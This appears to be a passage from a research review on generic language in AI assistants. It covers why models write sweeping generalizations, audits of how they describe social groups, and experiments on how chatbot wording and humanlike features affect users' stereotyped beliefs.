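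All 28 models were from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet or earlier, and most users do not ask an assistant to solve deduction puzzles. The more relevant risk is that a model will apply a group's supposed trait to an individual user. Avoiding this requires dropping a default assumption when new information contradicts it, which the best models were already good at. They may be worse at it when the generic is about women and the individual is a woman who likes machines, because a stereotype may be harder to set aside than a fact about birds.

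Abassy and colleagues also examined factors besides commonness and distinctiveness that might lead a model to accept a generic. Their twelve models included recent ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. The strongest influence was whether the model judged the sentence factually accurate. Models also accepted a generic more readily when the feature seemed characteristic of the category, and some accepted it less readily when they judged that it claimed too much. Strikingness, which matters in Leslie's account of how people judge generics, made almost no difference.

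In six of the smaller models, the researchers also altered the internal activity that represents these judgments. They gave a sentence the factual-accuracy signal of another sentence that the model had rated as more accurate. This raised the first sentence's acceptability rating in five of the six models, by up to 1.8 points on a seven-point scale. The result is better evidence that judgments of accuracy affect judgments of acceptability than a correlation between the two ratings.

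The finding about strikingness is mildly reassuring given Leslie's worry about minorities, but none of the sentences tested it on social groups. Checking generics for accuracy is also a poor safeguard, because an accurate generic can still mislead. For example, "Women prefer working with people" might be judged accurate because of the 15-point difference between women and men in the engineering survey.

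### Why models write so many

The simplest explanation is that models learned from text full of generics. *MGen* searched about 50 million documents from a collection used to train language models. It found 3.2 million generics and just under one million sentences with one of eleven quantifiers, such as "most", "some" or "usually". The most common word in the generics was "people", which was not among the 50 most common words in a sample of the full documents. "Women" and "children" were also frequent in the generics. Writers seem to use generics especially when writing about people.

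The search covered only present-tense sentences with a plural noun near the beginning and did not count percentages as quantifiers, so it gives a rough ratio, not the share of all sentences that are generic. This ratio is enough to explain why a model that imitates its training text writes generics, but not why models write more of them than students answering a similar question or doctors summarizing the same article.

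Models may write more generics because they carry the style of encyclopedias and textbooks into tasks where a person would write differently. Another possible reason is that they have no personal experience. Fomsgaard and colleagues found that questions calling for personal experience tended to produce less generic essays. A student who argues for community service can describe an afternoon at a food bank, while a model has to invent one or describe community service in general. Lack of experience could explain part of the gap in the essays, but not the summaries, where the models left out particulars that were in the text.

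Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that language models overgeneralize because of the training that turns them into assistants. During this training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer confident answers that apply widely, the model will learn to drop qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier research that found such training can make models express too much confidence. They also note that ChatGPT-4.5, which overgeneralized less than most of the newer models, was still a research preview. This is weak evidence because it concerns only one model, and its preview status doesn't show how much of this training it had received.

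The survey by Peters and colleagues contains evidence both for and against the idea that human preferences push models towards generics. Only 6% of participants chose the bare generic as the best way to report a finding, but participants rated hedged findings as less credible than generics when they saw them one at a time. None of them were comparing answers to train a model. People who do that judge whole answers, often on subjects they know little about, and may reward a confident tone without noticing which sentences are generic.

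It is also unclear why asking models to be accurate failed. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the failure to what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, though they warn against treating models as human. The results of Abassy and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. If a model's acceptance of a generic depends mainly on whether the generic is true, asking it to avoid inaccuracies would not steer it away from "dulaglutide is effective". This would explain why the request didn't help, but not why it did harm. Perhaps the models responded as if they had been asked to sound authoritative, and so wrote more firmly.

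Misreading generics may not explain why models overgeneralize. A model that took every generic to mean "all" should be reluctant to write one about a finding that holds for only 60% of women. A model that saw little difference between "women preferred" and "women prefer" would be more likely to overgeneralize, and Peters and colleagues found something closer to this when they asked models to rate how broad such statements were.

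Broad wording also seems to depend partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, where the model takes the most probable word at each step, than at 0.7. This suggests that in many cases the most probable summary was the restricted one, and the model generalized when it sampled less probable words. Ordinary users usually can't change the temperature in a chat product.

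Researchers could test these explanations directly by having one model summarize the same papers before and after its training as an assistant. If it wrote more generics afterward, the assistant training would be the cause. If it wrote them equally often, the cause would more likely be the text it learned from or the task. Apertus would be a good candidate, since researchers could also count the generics in its training text.

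The explanations lead to different expectations about how models describe social groups. If models mainly imitate their training text, where generics are most often about people, they should readily generalize about groups such as women and teenagers. Training as an assistant could make these generics less common, because the people who compare answers may object to "women are emotional" but not to "statins are effective."

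## How language models describe groups of people

In the most direct test of whether an assistant will generalize about social groups, the philosopher Tiffany Zhu (2026) questioned ChatGPT-3.5 and found that it sometimes generalized, sometimes hedged and sometimes refused, with no clear standard. It was inconsistent even about patterns that Zhu considers well documented, such as "women are more likely to get attacked while walking alone at night".

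Zhu, in the talk *How should AI talk about us?*, gives "Do immigrants hold lower-paying jobs?" as an example of the prompts. These invented replies illustrate the three kinds of answer:

- **Generalization:** "Yes, immigrants hold lower-paying jobs."
- **Hedge:** "Some immigrants do, but immigrants are a diverse group and every individual is different."
- **Refusal:** "I can't make generalizations about immigrants."

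The generalization gives no cause, so the user may attribute the low pay to what immigrants are like. The hedge would be true of almost any large group, including a well-paid one, so the user doesn't learn from it whether immigrants earn less. The refusal leaves the user with whatever they already believed. Zhu objects that hedging and refusing can play down structural inequality and make answers less accurate. A reply that compared the median wages of immigrants and other workers would report the pattern without a generic.

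Some hedging is reasonable, though. The sentence about women walking alone doesn't specify the comparison. It could mean they are more likely to be victims than men who walk alone at night, or than women who walk with a friend, and these claims need different evidence. An assistant could usefully limit the claim by stating which comparison it is making.

Zhu's qualitative study identifies tendencies in the replies but provides no dataset from which others could calculate how often ChatGPT generalized. This makes the inconsistency hard to interpret, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model hedged half of its answers at random, whatever the group. An auditor who asked one question about immigrants and one about nurses would have a 50% chance of seeing only one answer hedged, even though the model had no double standard. Asking each question many times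 would show whether the model hedged more often for one group than the other.

The prompts also contained the generalizations that ChatGPT had to accept, qualify or reject. When a user asks "Why do so few women become engineers?", the assistant chooses more of the wording and might write generics that it would reject if asked about them directly. Zhu's results cover only ChatGPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so they don't show how current assistants behave.

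In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) collected stereotypes that Reddit users had reported about themselves and had models fill in the missing part of sentences such as "I am German and I …". One small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, refused 173 times. Of these refusals, 55 concerned gender, 44 race and only 12 nationality or place of origin, although nationality and origin accounted for the most stereotypes. A model may therefore be more cautious about groups that its developers regard as sensitive. An audit that asked only about women and ethnic minorities could miss generics about other groups, such as Germans.

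### Describing members as alike

A model can make a group seem uniform without writing any generics. If an assistant wrote 100 biographies of invented Asian American women and 60 of them mentioned strict parents, each sentence could be about a single woman, and no biography would look strange on its own. Researchers use the term "homogeneity bias" for the tendency to describe members of some groups as more alike than members of others.

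*Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024) compared texts that ChatGPT wrote about people of different races and genders. The texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than those about white Americans. Texts about women were also more alike than texts about men, but the differences were small and appeared consistently only among African and Hispanic Americans.

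Homogeneity bias comes close to the kind strand of essentialism, but it is unclear how texts with this bias affect readers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, specific statements about individual Zarpies lowered people's estimates of how much Zarpies had in common. But each of those Zarpies had a different oddity, whereas a model with homogeneity bias gives many individuals the same one. Readers would also have to see many texts about one group to notice the repetition, and most users ask for only a few.

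The bias depends on how researchers measure it. One measure, the probability of differentiation, is the chance that two randomly chosen answers about a group will differ. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each answer, it equals:

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Suppose a model completes a sentence about how someone spends the weekend. If 50% of its answers for one group are "cooking", 30% are "reading" and 20% are "running", the probability that two randomly drawn answers differ is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.62. If every answer is "cooking", the probability is 0.

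*Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) applied this measure to GPT-4's completions of prompts about everyday situations. The prompts signaled race and gender through first names, with 15 names for each combination. The study found that the bias was brittle, so results from one set of prompts may not predict what users see with other prompts. The choice of names for Asian men was also limited, because the source list had only 16.

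Even if a model makes groups seem uniform, the text that people would otherwise see may make them seem even more uniform. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* collected more than 30,000 descriptions of 240 Chinese social groups from the language models Ernie and Qwen and from the search engine Baidu. The models' descriptions were much more varied than Baidu's search completions. This is rare evidence on how models compare with an older source, but search completions are based on what people type, and the pages they go on to read may be more varied. The study also collected descriptive terms, so it doesn't show whether the models would apply a term to "northerners" or to "some northerners" in a full answer.

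Models also rely on stereotypes when they speak as members of a group. Penn State describes a study in which researchers asked chatbots in assigned roles about their defining traits and skills, then compared the answers with those of real people from similar backgrounds. The chatbots used more stereotyped language than the people did. One playing a 50-year-old African American woman mentioned gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A count of generics would miss such answers because they are in the first person. But a user who wanted to know what such a person thinks might well apply them to the group.

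The same applies to fiction. In one of the few audits of recent assistants, *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Men in the stories tended to have plans, ambitions and futures, while women had emotions, relationships and people to care for. This was an informal test for a newspaper opinion piece, so it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is, but it suggests that removing generics from assistants' answers would not remove stereotypes from their stories.

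### Abstract wording

People tend to describe behavior in more abstract terms when it fits a stereotype, which psychologists call linguistic expectancy bias. Someone who expects Germans to be punctual might call a German colleague "reliable" but say that an Italian colleague "arrived at nine". *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* cites similar evidence that people use more abstract terms for the bad behavior of groups they don't belong to. An abstract word such as "reliable" presents the behavior as a lasting trait, as a generic does, but the sentence can still be about one person.

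Sommerauer and colleagues tested six open models for this bias. They asked for short texts about a member of a group who had one of three kinds of attribute:

- a stereotypical one, such as a German who is always on time
- its negation, such as a German who is not always on time
- a random one, such as a German who hates mice

The models wrote either as a general assistant or as one of 11 personas, such as a conservative or a member of Generation Z. The researchers measured how concrete and how specific the words were, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and how often the texts contained negations.

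All three kinds of text were about equally abstract, although the human bias would have made the stereotypical texts the most abstract. The personas also made little difference. The largest Qwen model's stereotypical texts had an average concreteness of 2.99 when it wrote as an assistant, 2.95 with political personas and 2.98 with generational ones.

Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all of the texts convey stereotyped descriptions, whatever the attribute. But if a model writes as abstractly about a German who hates mice as about a punctual one, the stereotype can't be what makes the writing abstract. A simpler explanation is that these models write abstractly about everyone, which would fit the high genericity scores of models' essays on topics unrelated to social groups.

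The Reddit comments had an average concreteness of 3.35, against 3.06 for the LLaMA models and 2.92 for the Qwen models. This comparison with human writing is inconclusive because the comments were mostly brief confessions about the writers themselves, averaging about 27 words and punctuation marks, whereas the models wrote about other people, often at greater length. People might also be less concrete if they had to write a paragraph about a stranger.

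The measures also do not distinguish generic from specific statements. The concreteness score averages the ratings of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a text, so "Germans arrive on time" and "this German arrives on time" get the same score. A model could replace all its generics about people with specific statements without changing its concreteness score.

### Which quantifiers fit a stereotype

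A language model may treat "Catalans are lovely" as a claim about some, most or all Catalans. To find out which, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues put "all", "most" and "some" in front of such sentences and measured how well a model could predict the ending after each. They counted the quantifier that made the ending most predictable as the best one.

One of the sentences that the researchers wrote about invented groups is "craguils are murderers". If a model gives the word "murderers" a probability of 2% after "all craguils are", 1% after "most craguils are" and 0.5% after "some craguils are", the method selects "all". It would do so even if the model almost never began a sentence with "all craguils", because the method compares only how probable the ending is after each beginning.

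The researchers applied the method to 504 stereotypes about real and invented groups, using the language model Mistral-7B. They tested the original version and one trained to follow users' requests, a process called instruction tuning. They worded each sentence in three ways, for example "Catalans are lovely", "Catalan people are lovely" and "people who are Catalan are lovely".

| Stereotype | Wording | Most common best quantifier |
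|---|---|---|
| Positive | Most wordings | Most |
| Negative, real group | "Xs" or "X people" | All |
| Negative, real group | "People who are X" | Some |
| Negative, invented group | All three wordings | All |

For real groups, instruction tuning shifted the results from "all" towards "some", which suggests that it reduced bias. For invented groups, the tuned model still often favored "all" for negative stereotypes, even with the wording "people who are". The tuning may therefore have made the model more careful about familiar stereotypes but not about sweeping claims in general. This would matter for users who ask about a little-known community, since generics should influence people most when they know little about the group.

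Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues suggest that negative stereotypes go with "all" because their content is striking. But the stereotypes about real groups differed in more than tone, since the negative ones came from a collection of offensive posts and the researchers generated the positive ones from groups' traditions and culture. The sentences about invented groups avoid this problem, but some of them differ in grammar. "Murderers" is a noun that names a type of person, while "warm and hospitable" are adjectives. Pairs such as "craguils are murderers" and "craguils are healers" would make a fairer test.

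The researchers compare the preference for "all" to a human tendency to overestimate how common dangerous traits are. Yet in Cella and colleagues' experiments, people gave lower estimates after dangerous generics than after neutral ones. The model's preference may have another source, such as the way people phrase insults. If hostile posts often contain "all of them are criminals", then "criminals" will be easy to predict after "all", regardless of what readers would conclude from a plain generic.

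The study also treats it as a sign of prejudice when a model interprets a stereotype as a claim about all members of a group. But the model could be representing what a hostile speaker means without agreeing. The study examined probabilities, not text the model wrote, so it doesn't show whether an assistant would tell a user that all members of a group are dangerous, or bring up the stereotype at all.

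### How often people generalize about groups on Twitter

An audit of assistants needs a human baseline, and posts on Twitter, now X, provide one. In *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?*, Peters and Ojea Quintana (2024) trained a classifier to detect generics about people and applied it to 1,071,265 English tweets from 2022 that mentioned political, ethnic or gender groups. Only 22.4% contained such a generic, despite the common claim that generics are everywhere in conversation.

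| Groups mentioned | Tweets | Share with a generic | Share of those generics tweets that were negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 684,526 | 21.2% | 80.5% |
| Ethnic | 211,344 | 29.8% | 72.7% |
| Gender | 175,395 | 18.2% | 50.1% |

Generics were most common in tweets about ethnic groups, though those about political groups were more often negative. The researchers had expected political groups to attract the most generics, because hostility towards political opponents is more socially acceptable than hostility towards ethnic groups. They removed about 400,000 tweets that mentioned more than one of these types of group, so the figures probably leave out many tweets about groups such as Black women.

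The classifier's errors could make the true rate quite different from 22.4%. Its F1 score was 0.72, which combines precision, the share of the tweets it flags that really contain generics, and recall, the share of all tweets with generics that it flags. With that score, precision could be 60% and recall 90%, in which case the true rate would be 22.4% × 0.6 / 0.9, or about 15%. If the two figures were reversed, it would be about 34%. The classifier also used a broad definition of generics, which included ungrammatical tweets and combinations of text and pictures that implied a generalization.

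Tweets with generics received more likes and retweets than those without, which is relevant to the suspicion that human approval teaches models to generalize. But the effects were tiny (r = 0.01 for likes and 0.02 for retweets) and may have had other causes. About 74% of tweets with generics were negative, compared with 62% of the rest, and anger may attract attention whether or not a tweet contains a generic.

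Researchers can't directly compare the 22.4% figure for tweets with the share of an assistant's replies that contain a generic, because replies are usually longer than tweets. Suppose that tweets have two sentences each and 12% of the sentences are generic, while replies have ten sentences each and 5% are generic. If sentences are independent, 23% of the tweets but 40% of the replies will contain at least one generic. The assistant would seem to use generics more, although its sentences were less than half as likely to be generic. A fair comparison would measure the share of generic sentences in human and AI answers to the same questions.

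### Counting generics in assistants' replies

Existing tools could do much of this counting. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) uses a language model to label features of a sentence, such as whether it names a social group, what grammatical form the name takes and whether the sentence explains the behavior it describes. A formula based on people's rankings of stereotypes then turns the labels into a score for how strongly the wording signals a stereotype.

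The method builds on a theory that distinguishes three levels of information, shown here with examples based on the engineering survey.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| What an individual did on one occasion | "Ana left the machine shop early" |
| A lasting trait of an individual | "Ana prefers working with people" |
| A lasting trait of a group | "Women prefer working with people" |

Researchers could count generics by using the labels without the score. They would select sentences that attribute a lasting trait to a group, then separate those with a quantifier, such as "most women", from those without one. Fomsgaard and colleagues' genericity score could also help count generics if researchers applied it only to clauses about people and checked separately for quantifiers.

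Görge and colleagues found that models generally recognized the words for a group well but sometimes misjudged the behavior or trait. This is a problem for counting generics because the same judgment separates "boys play football" from "boys are playing football outside". Larger models did better, with LLaMA 3.3 70B and GPT-4 about equal. Adding more examples to the prompt also significantly improved the results. The researchers tested the method on sentences from a collection of stereotypes, so it would need a new test on assistants' replies, where most sentences may not be about groups.

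Generics are also harder to count in assistants' replies because an assistant may mention a generic in order to reject it, as in "Some people believe that women are bad drivers, but accident data don't support this." Researchers should count such sentences separately, because readers will probably learn something different from them than from generics that the assistant asserts. They should also record who introduced the generalization, because repeating a user's claim about immigrants is different behavior from volunteering it.

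None of these audits reports what share of an assistant's sentences about people are generic. *Not What, But How* comes closer, but it measures the share of responses, rather than sentences, that contain generalizing language about groups, and it includes other generalizations as well as generics.

Researchers would also have to correct the count for the tool's mistakes, especially if assistants rarely write generics about people. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's sentences are such generics, and that the tool catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other sentences. It would then report a rate of about 7%, and nearly three-quarters of the sentences it flagged would not be generics. Researchers could estimate the true rate by having people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged sentences.

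## Whether users believe what a chatbot says about groups

Rhodes and colleagues propose that generics work partly as clues to what a speaker thinks of a category. If so, their effect on essentialism should depend on how much the speaker seems to know. A newcomer to a town has good reason to believe a longtime resident who says "people here love to sing", but much less reason to believe a tourist who says it an hour after arriving.

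### Knowledgeable and unknowledgeable speakers

Stephenson, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaker knowledge modulates the effects of generic language on essentialist beliefs*, tested this prediction in two studies with 448 children aged five to nine and 433 adults. A narrator invited participants to explore a town. Some heard that the narrator had "lived in this town for a long time" and knew its people well, while others heard that the narrator had never been there before. Participants answered questions to check that they had understood this, such as whether the narrator would know where the park was. In the first study, about 95% of their answers were correct.

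Eight videos followed, each showing a Zarpie with an odd feature, such as drawing stars on her knees. The narrator described the feature with either a generic or a specific statement. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups, which differed in the wording and the narrator's background. In the first study, participants watched all the videos before completing the same four kinds of task as in the experiment by Benitez and colleagues, on explanations, flexibility, similarity between members and inheritance.

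The table shows how much generic wording raised the odds of an essentialist answer, compared with specific wording.

| Participants | Knowledgeable speaker | Unknowledgeable speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, first study | 2.2 times | No reliable effect |
| Adults, second study | 3.01 times | No significant effect |
| Children, first study | 1.2 times, whoever spoke | 1.2 times, whoever spoke |
| Children, second study | 3.15 times | No significant effect |

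Stephenson and colleagues treat these figures as showing how many times as likely essentialist answers were, but they are odds ratios, which make the effect look larger when read that way. If 30% of answers were essentialist after specific statements, an odds ratio of 2.2 would raise that to 49%, and one of 3.01 to 56%. Either would still be a large change for eight short sentences to produce.

The children in the first study understood who knew the town, but this didn't affect their answers. Stephenson and colleagues suspected that by the time the children were questioned, they remembered the generics but had forgotten about the speaker. So in the second study, they asked a question right after each video, and children responded much as adults did. A further analysis suggested that sensitivity to the speaker's knowledge begins at about age seven, though the evidence for a difference between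 ages was weak.

Adults might also forget the speaker after a longer delay. The adults in these studies finished within about 15 minutes. A user who doubts a generic when they read it in a chatbot's answer could, a month later, remember the generic but not where it came from, so their doubts about the source would no longer keep them from believing it.

The unknowledgeable narrator, a visitor, also sounded unsure, introducing Zarpies with "I'm not sure if this is true", while the resident said that they lived in the town. Adults may have been responding to this hedging and not to the narrator's background. The difference matters for assistants because a model can write confidently about a community that its training text barely covers.

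The second study also provides weaker evidence about belief in inner causes than about belief in kinds. For this study, Stephenson and colleagues list trials on explanations, flexibility and similarity between members, but none on inheritance. Its larger effects may therefore mean only that people saw Zarpies as more alike and more bound to their habits.

### Conclusions about the group that goes unmentioned

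A sentence from a knowledgeable speaker can also influence beliefs about people it doesn't mention. Moty and Rhodes (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Things We Say*, invented a town with two groups, Zarpies and Gorps. A narrator told children a few facts about each group, then described a Zarpie's skill in generic or specific wording.

The children then met a new Zarpie and a new Gorp and said whether each was good at the same thing, such as baking pizza. Warren (2021), in *Describing groups to children using generic language*, reports that children who had heard the generic were more likely to say that the new Zarpie could bake pizza and also that the new Gorp could not. The first study included 287 children aged four to six and 56 adults. Children drew the conclusion about Gorps from age four and a half, and nearly all seven-year-olds and adults drew it.

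In the third study, with 181 children and 65 adults, children drew the conclusion about Gorps only when the narrator lived in the neighborhood, so they probably did not assume that two contrasting groups are opposites in every way. They seem to have reasoned that someone who knew both groups would have mentioned the Gorps if they could bake too.

By the same reasoning, someone who reads "women prefer working with people" may conclude that men don't, even though the sentence never mentions men. That conclusion would be wrong about 45% of the men in the imaginary engineering survey, who preferred working with people.

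However, a user's question may weaken this inference. Nobody asked the narrator about Zarpies, so the narrator's choice to talk about them was informative. An assistant asked about women has an obvious reason to leave men out. The inference should be stronger when a user asks about engineers in general and the assistant brings up women. Researchers could test this by having a character in the video ask about Zarpies before the narrator speaks.

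A user can believe that Gorps can't bake pizza without believing that they were born unable to. Moty and Rhodes's experiments show that generics can make two groups seem more different from each other, which is closer to the kind strand of essentialism than to the causal one.

### Whether an assistant counts as knowledgeable

The narrators in these experiments learned about the town by living there. An assistant has no such experience, but its model has learned from text by many people who do, so users could reasonably treat it like either the resident or the visitor. The available evidence is about whether users trust its answers to factual questions, along with a few studies of political topics.

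Many people go to assistants for information. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center. About half used chatbots, and about four in ten used them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results, so some people who don't use chatbots also read AI-written text.

People can use chatbots without trusting them. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that people who get health information from chatbots are more likely to call it convenient than accurate. But someone can doubt chatbots in general and still accept a particular answer, so experiments that record what people do with an answer are more informative.

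In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and could change their answers. In the first experiment, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant.

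Some participants in this experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose model had always been right accepted its position, as did 61% of those whose model had been wrong all four times. The model's record made no reliable difference to participants who received no feedback. They accepted the position of a model that had always been wrong 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right.

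Users who ask about groups are mostly like the participants who got no feedback. They don't find out afterward whether women really prefer working with people, or why. Checking the claim against people they know doesn't help much, because a few exceptions don't refute a generic. So an assistant could be wrong about groups for years without its users trusting it less.

Still, these questions differ from questions about women or immigrants. Jones and colleagues deliberately picked questions that participants were unsure about, so participants' average confidence in their initial answers to the fifth question was only 21%. When the model disagreed with a participant, each extra 10 points of the participant's initial confidence lowered the model's odds of success by about 11%. People who already have firm views about women should be harder to persuade, much as Zhang and colleagues' model of a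 listener predicts for familiar groups. Jones and colleagues also instructed GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible, whereas an ordinary assistant answering a question has no such instruction.

In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. The human advisors were other participants, not experts. The result suggests that people find a model more convincing than a stranger with no special knowledge, but not that they would trust it over an encyclopedia or a teacher.

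The gap could also come from what the advisors wrote rather than who they were. The instructions in the first experiment, for instance, mentioned only "an advisor" and not that it was a language model. Studies that change only the label, however, suggest that the stated author does matter. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that people rating comments trusted those labeled as human-written more than those labeled as AI-written, and that familiarity with AI didn't remove the labels' influence.

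These findings are compatible. An AI label may make readers trust a text less, but a fluent model can offset this by giving reasons and answering objections. Chatbot users already know the text comes from AI, so the label's effect is always present. But a single generic in the middle of an answer usually comes without an argument, so it may not benefit from the advantage that models have in conversation.

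Two other results are closer to the subject of social groups. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, cite a 2021 study by Zarouali and colleagues in which people read a news story about immigration that went against their views. They agreed with the story more, and found its source more credible, when it came from a chatbot than when it came from a news website. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning gave people some protection before a conversation in which a model tried to change their attitudes. Users' opinion of the speaker therefore seems to affect how far an assistant can influence them, as it did with the narrators.

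### Chatbots that endorse a stereotype

A user can notice what a sentence implies without accepting it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences like "girls are just as good as boys at math", whose grammar makes boys the standard of comparison. They found that people don't necessarily agree with the stereotype they infer from such a sentence. So researchers have to ask whether users believe an assistant's generalization, as well as whether they understand it.

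In *Stereo-typing*, Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues (2024) had 990 people interact with a chatbot that endorsed the false stereotype that men outperform women in mathematics. Some participants saw the reply appear with a typing animation, as if someone were writing it, while others saw it without one. The animation increased women's belief in the stereotype and their willingness to share it.

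The researchers' 2025 conference abstract, also called *Stereo-Typing*, gives a p-value below .001 for the effect on women's belief but no effect size. If half of the participants were women, and the researchers compared two equal groups of them, a p-value that low implies an observed difference of at least about 0.3 standard deviations. That would be a sizable effect for a small change in how text appears on a screen.

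Later experiments found a narrower effect. Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2026) gave some chatbots lifelike features in two preregistered experiments with 2,065 American adults. *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* reports that politically conservative women rated the stereotype as more accurate when the chatbot had these features. Liberal women and conservative men did not, according to the fuller account in *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Reinforce the Credibility of a Sexist Stereotype*. The earlier effect on women in general may have come largely from conservative women, or the typing animation may work differently from the other features.

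A newer version of the research, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, reports four experiments with 2,774 adults. In the last experiment, the chatbot stated a different gender stereotype that liberals are more inclined to believe. This time the lifelike features influenced liberal women, but only indirectly, through how the women perceived the chatbot. The researchers speculate that women are most susceptible when a stereotype both threatens their identity and fits their politics.

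The explanation for these effects is that lifelike features make the chatbot seem to have a mind, so people find it more trustworthy and its claims more believable. This fits the idea that listeners treat a generic as a clue to what the speaker thinks, since only a speaker with thoughts can give such a clue. But the experiments randomly assigned the chatbot's features, not people's perceptions of it, so people who were more inclined to believe the chatbot may have rated it as more trustworthy for that reason.

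These experiments varied how a stereotype was delivered. Participants heard it with or without the animation or the lifelike features, so the difference between the groups doesn't show how much the stereotype itself changed anyone's mind. Women who saw no animation might also have come to believe it more, or they might have rejected it and become more skeptical. The experiments also didn't compare "men outperform women in mathematics" with a statement of the average scores and how much the two groups' scores overlap.

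The accuracy ratings that Williams-Ceci and colleagues collected also can't distinguish stereotyping from essentialism, because a woman who accepted the stereotype would give the same rating whether she attributed the difference to schooling or to the brain.

Images can convey a pattern about a group without any sentence. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues simulated interactions between 1,881 people and an AI image generator. When the prompt named an occupation such as physicist, the pictures showed mostly the stereotypical gender, an even balance or mostly the other gender. The researchers then measured implicit gender bias and found that biased output can affect it. So AI output may strengthen associations without generics, which is another reason not to attribute every effect of a chatbot to its grammar.

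### Talking with GPT-4o about immigrants

Jeboda and colleagues studied a longer exchange. In their preregistered experiment, 658 non-Latine white American adults had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, whose replies were about 150 words each. Participants first gave their opinion on how immigrants from Latin America and other Americans should live together. Depending on its instructions, the model then emphasized a shared American identity, emphasized the value of being both American and Latin American, emphasized the differences between the groups, or changed the subject to technology.

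In the conversations about differences, the model raised language barriers, contrasting values and the tensions they could cause. If a chatbot can make people see a group as a separate kind of person, these conversations should have had that effect. Afterward, participants rated statements such as "I see immigrants from Latin America as a separate group from Americans". The table shows the change relative to the technology conversations, in standard deviations.

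| Emphasis of the conversation | Sees immigrants as a separate group | Sees them as both American and a distinct group | Sees them simply as Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | −0.32 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Both identities | −0.29 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| Differences | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.02 |

Only the two reductions in the first column and the increase of 0.39 were statistically significant. Conversations that stressed what people share made immigrants seem less separate, but those that stressed differences had no measurable effect. Jeboda and colleagues suggest that participants discounted or resisted a message that openly set the groups against each other.

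This is only partly reassuring. The confidence interval for the conversations about differences includes an increase in separateness of about 0.17 standard deviations, which could matter across millions of users. Language about shared American identity was also about as prominent in these conversations as in those meant to promote that identity, so they may have been less divisive than the researchers intended. People may also resist a chatbot that argues for division more than one that says something similar in passing. A user who asks for help with an essay on immigration and reads "immigrants prefer to live among themselves" has no particular reason to resist the claim.

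The positive effects are less certain because the researchers excluded people who couldn't identify what the chatbot had mostly talked about. This removed 34.8% of participants from the shared-identity conversations and 25.4% from those about both identities, but only 2% from those about technology. The original rule would have removed 65.2% of the shared-identity group, but the researchers loosened it for that group. The remaining participants in that group may have been more attentive, or more receptive, than the control group. The comparison for conversations about differences is more reliable because only 8.2% of those participants failed the check.

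The experiment measured whom people count as "us" and "them", which overlaps with essentialism but isn't the same. Someone may regard immigrants as fellow Americans and still think they are born hardworking. The experiment also didn't control the grammar of the conversations, which differed in theme, because GPT-4o composed each reply to suit the participant. A model could easily write "immigrants enrich their neighborhoods" under one set of instructions and "immigrants keep to themselves" under another, and both sentences are equally generic.

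Participants answered these questions right after the conversation, so the study can't show whether the changes lasted. Jeboda and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues that tested participants again later. Among people who believed a conspiracy theory, three rounds of conversation with an AI reduced that belief by 19.4%, compared with 2.9% in a control group, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A conversation with a chatbot can therefore have lasting effects, at least when the chatbot offers detailed arguments against a specific claim.

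### The missing experiment on wording

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read generic or quantified wording in an assistant's replies and then measured their essentialism. The closest study is probably *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study of 304 Americans. Participants rated from 0 to 100% how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI response and rated the claim or opinion again.

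Wu and colleagues varied how confident the AI's responses sounded and how much detail they contained. Detailed responses with medium confidence were associated with the largest changes in belief. Very confident responses also moved people's ratings but were less likely to make them switch sides. When the AI sounded unsure, participants more often moved away from its position, and some of them had misunderstood that position.

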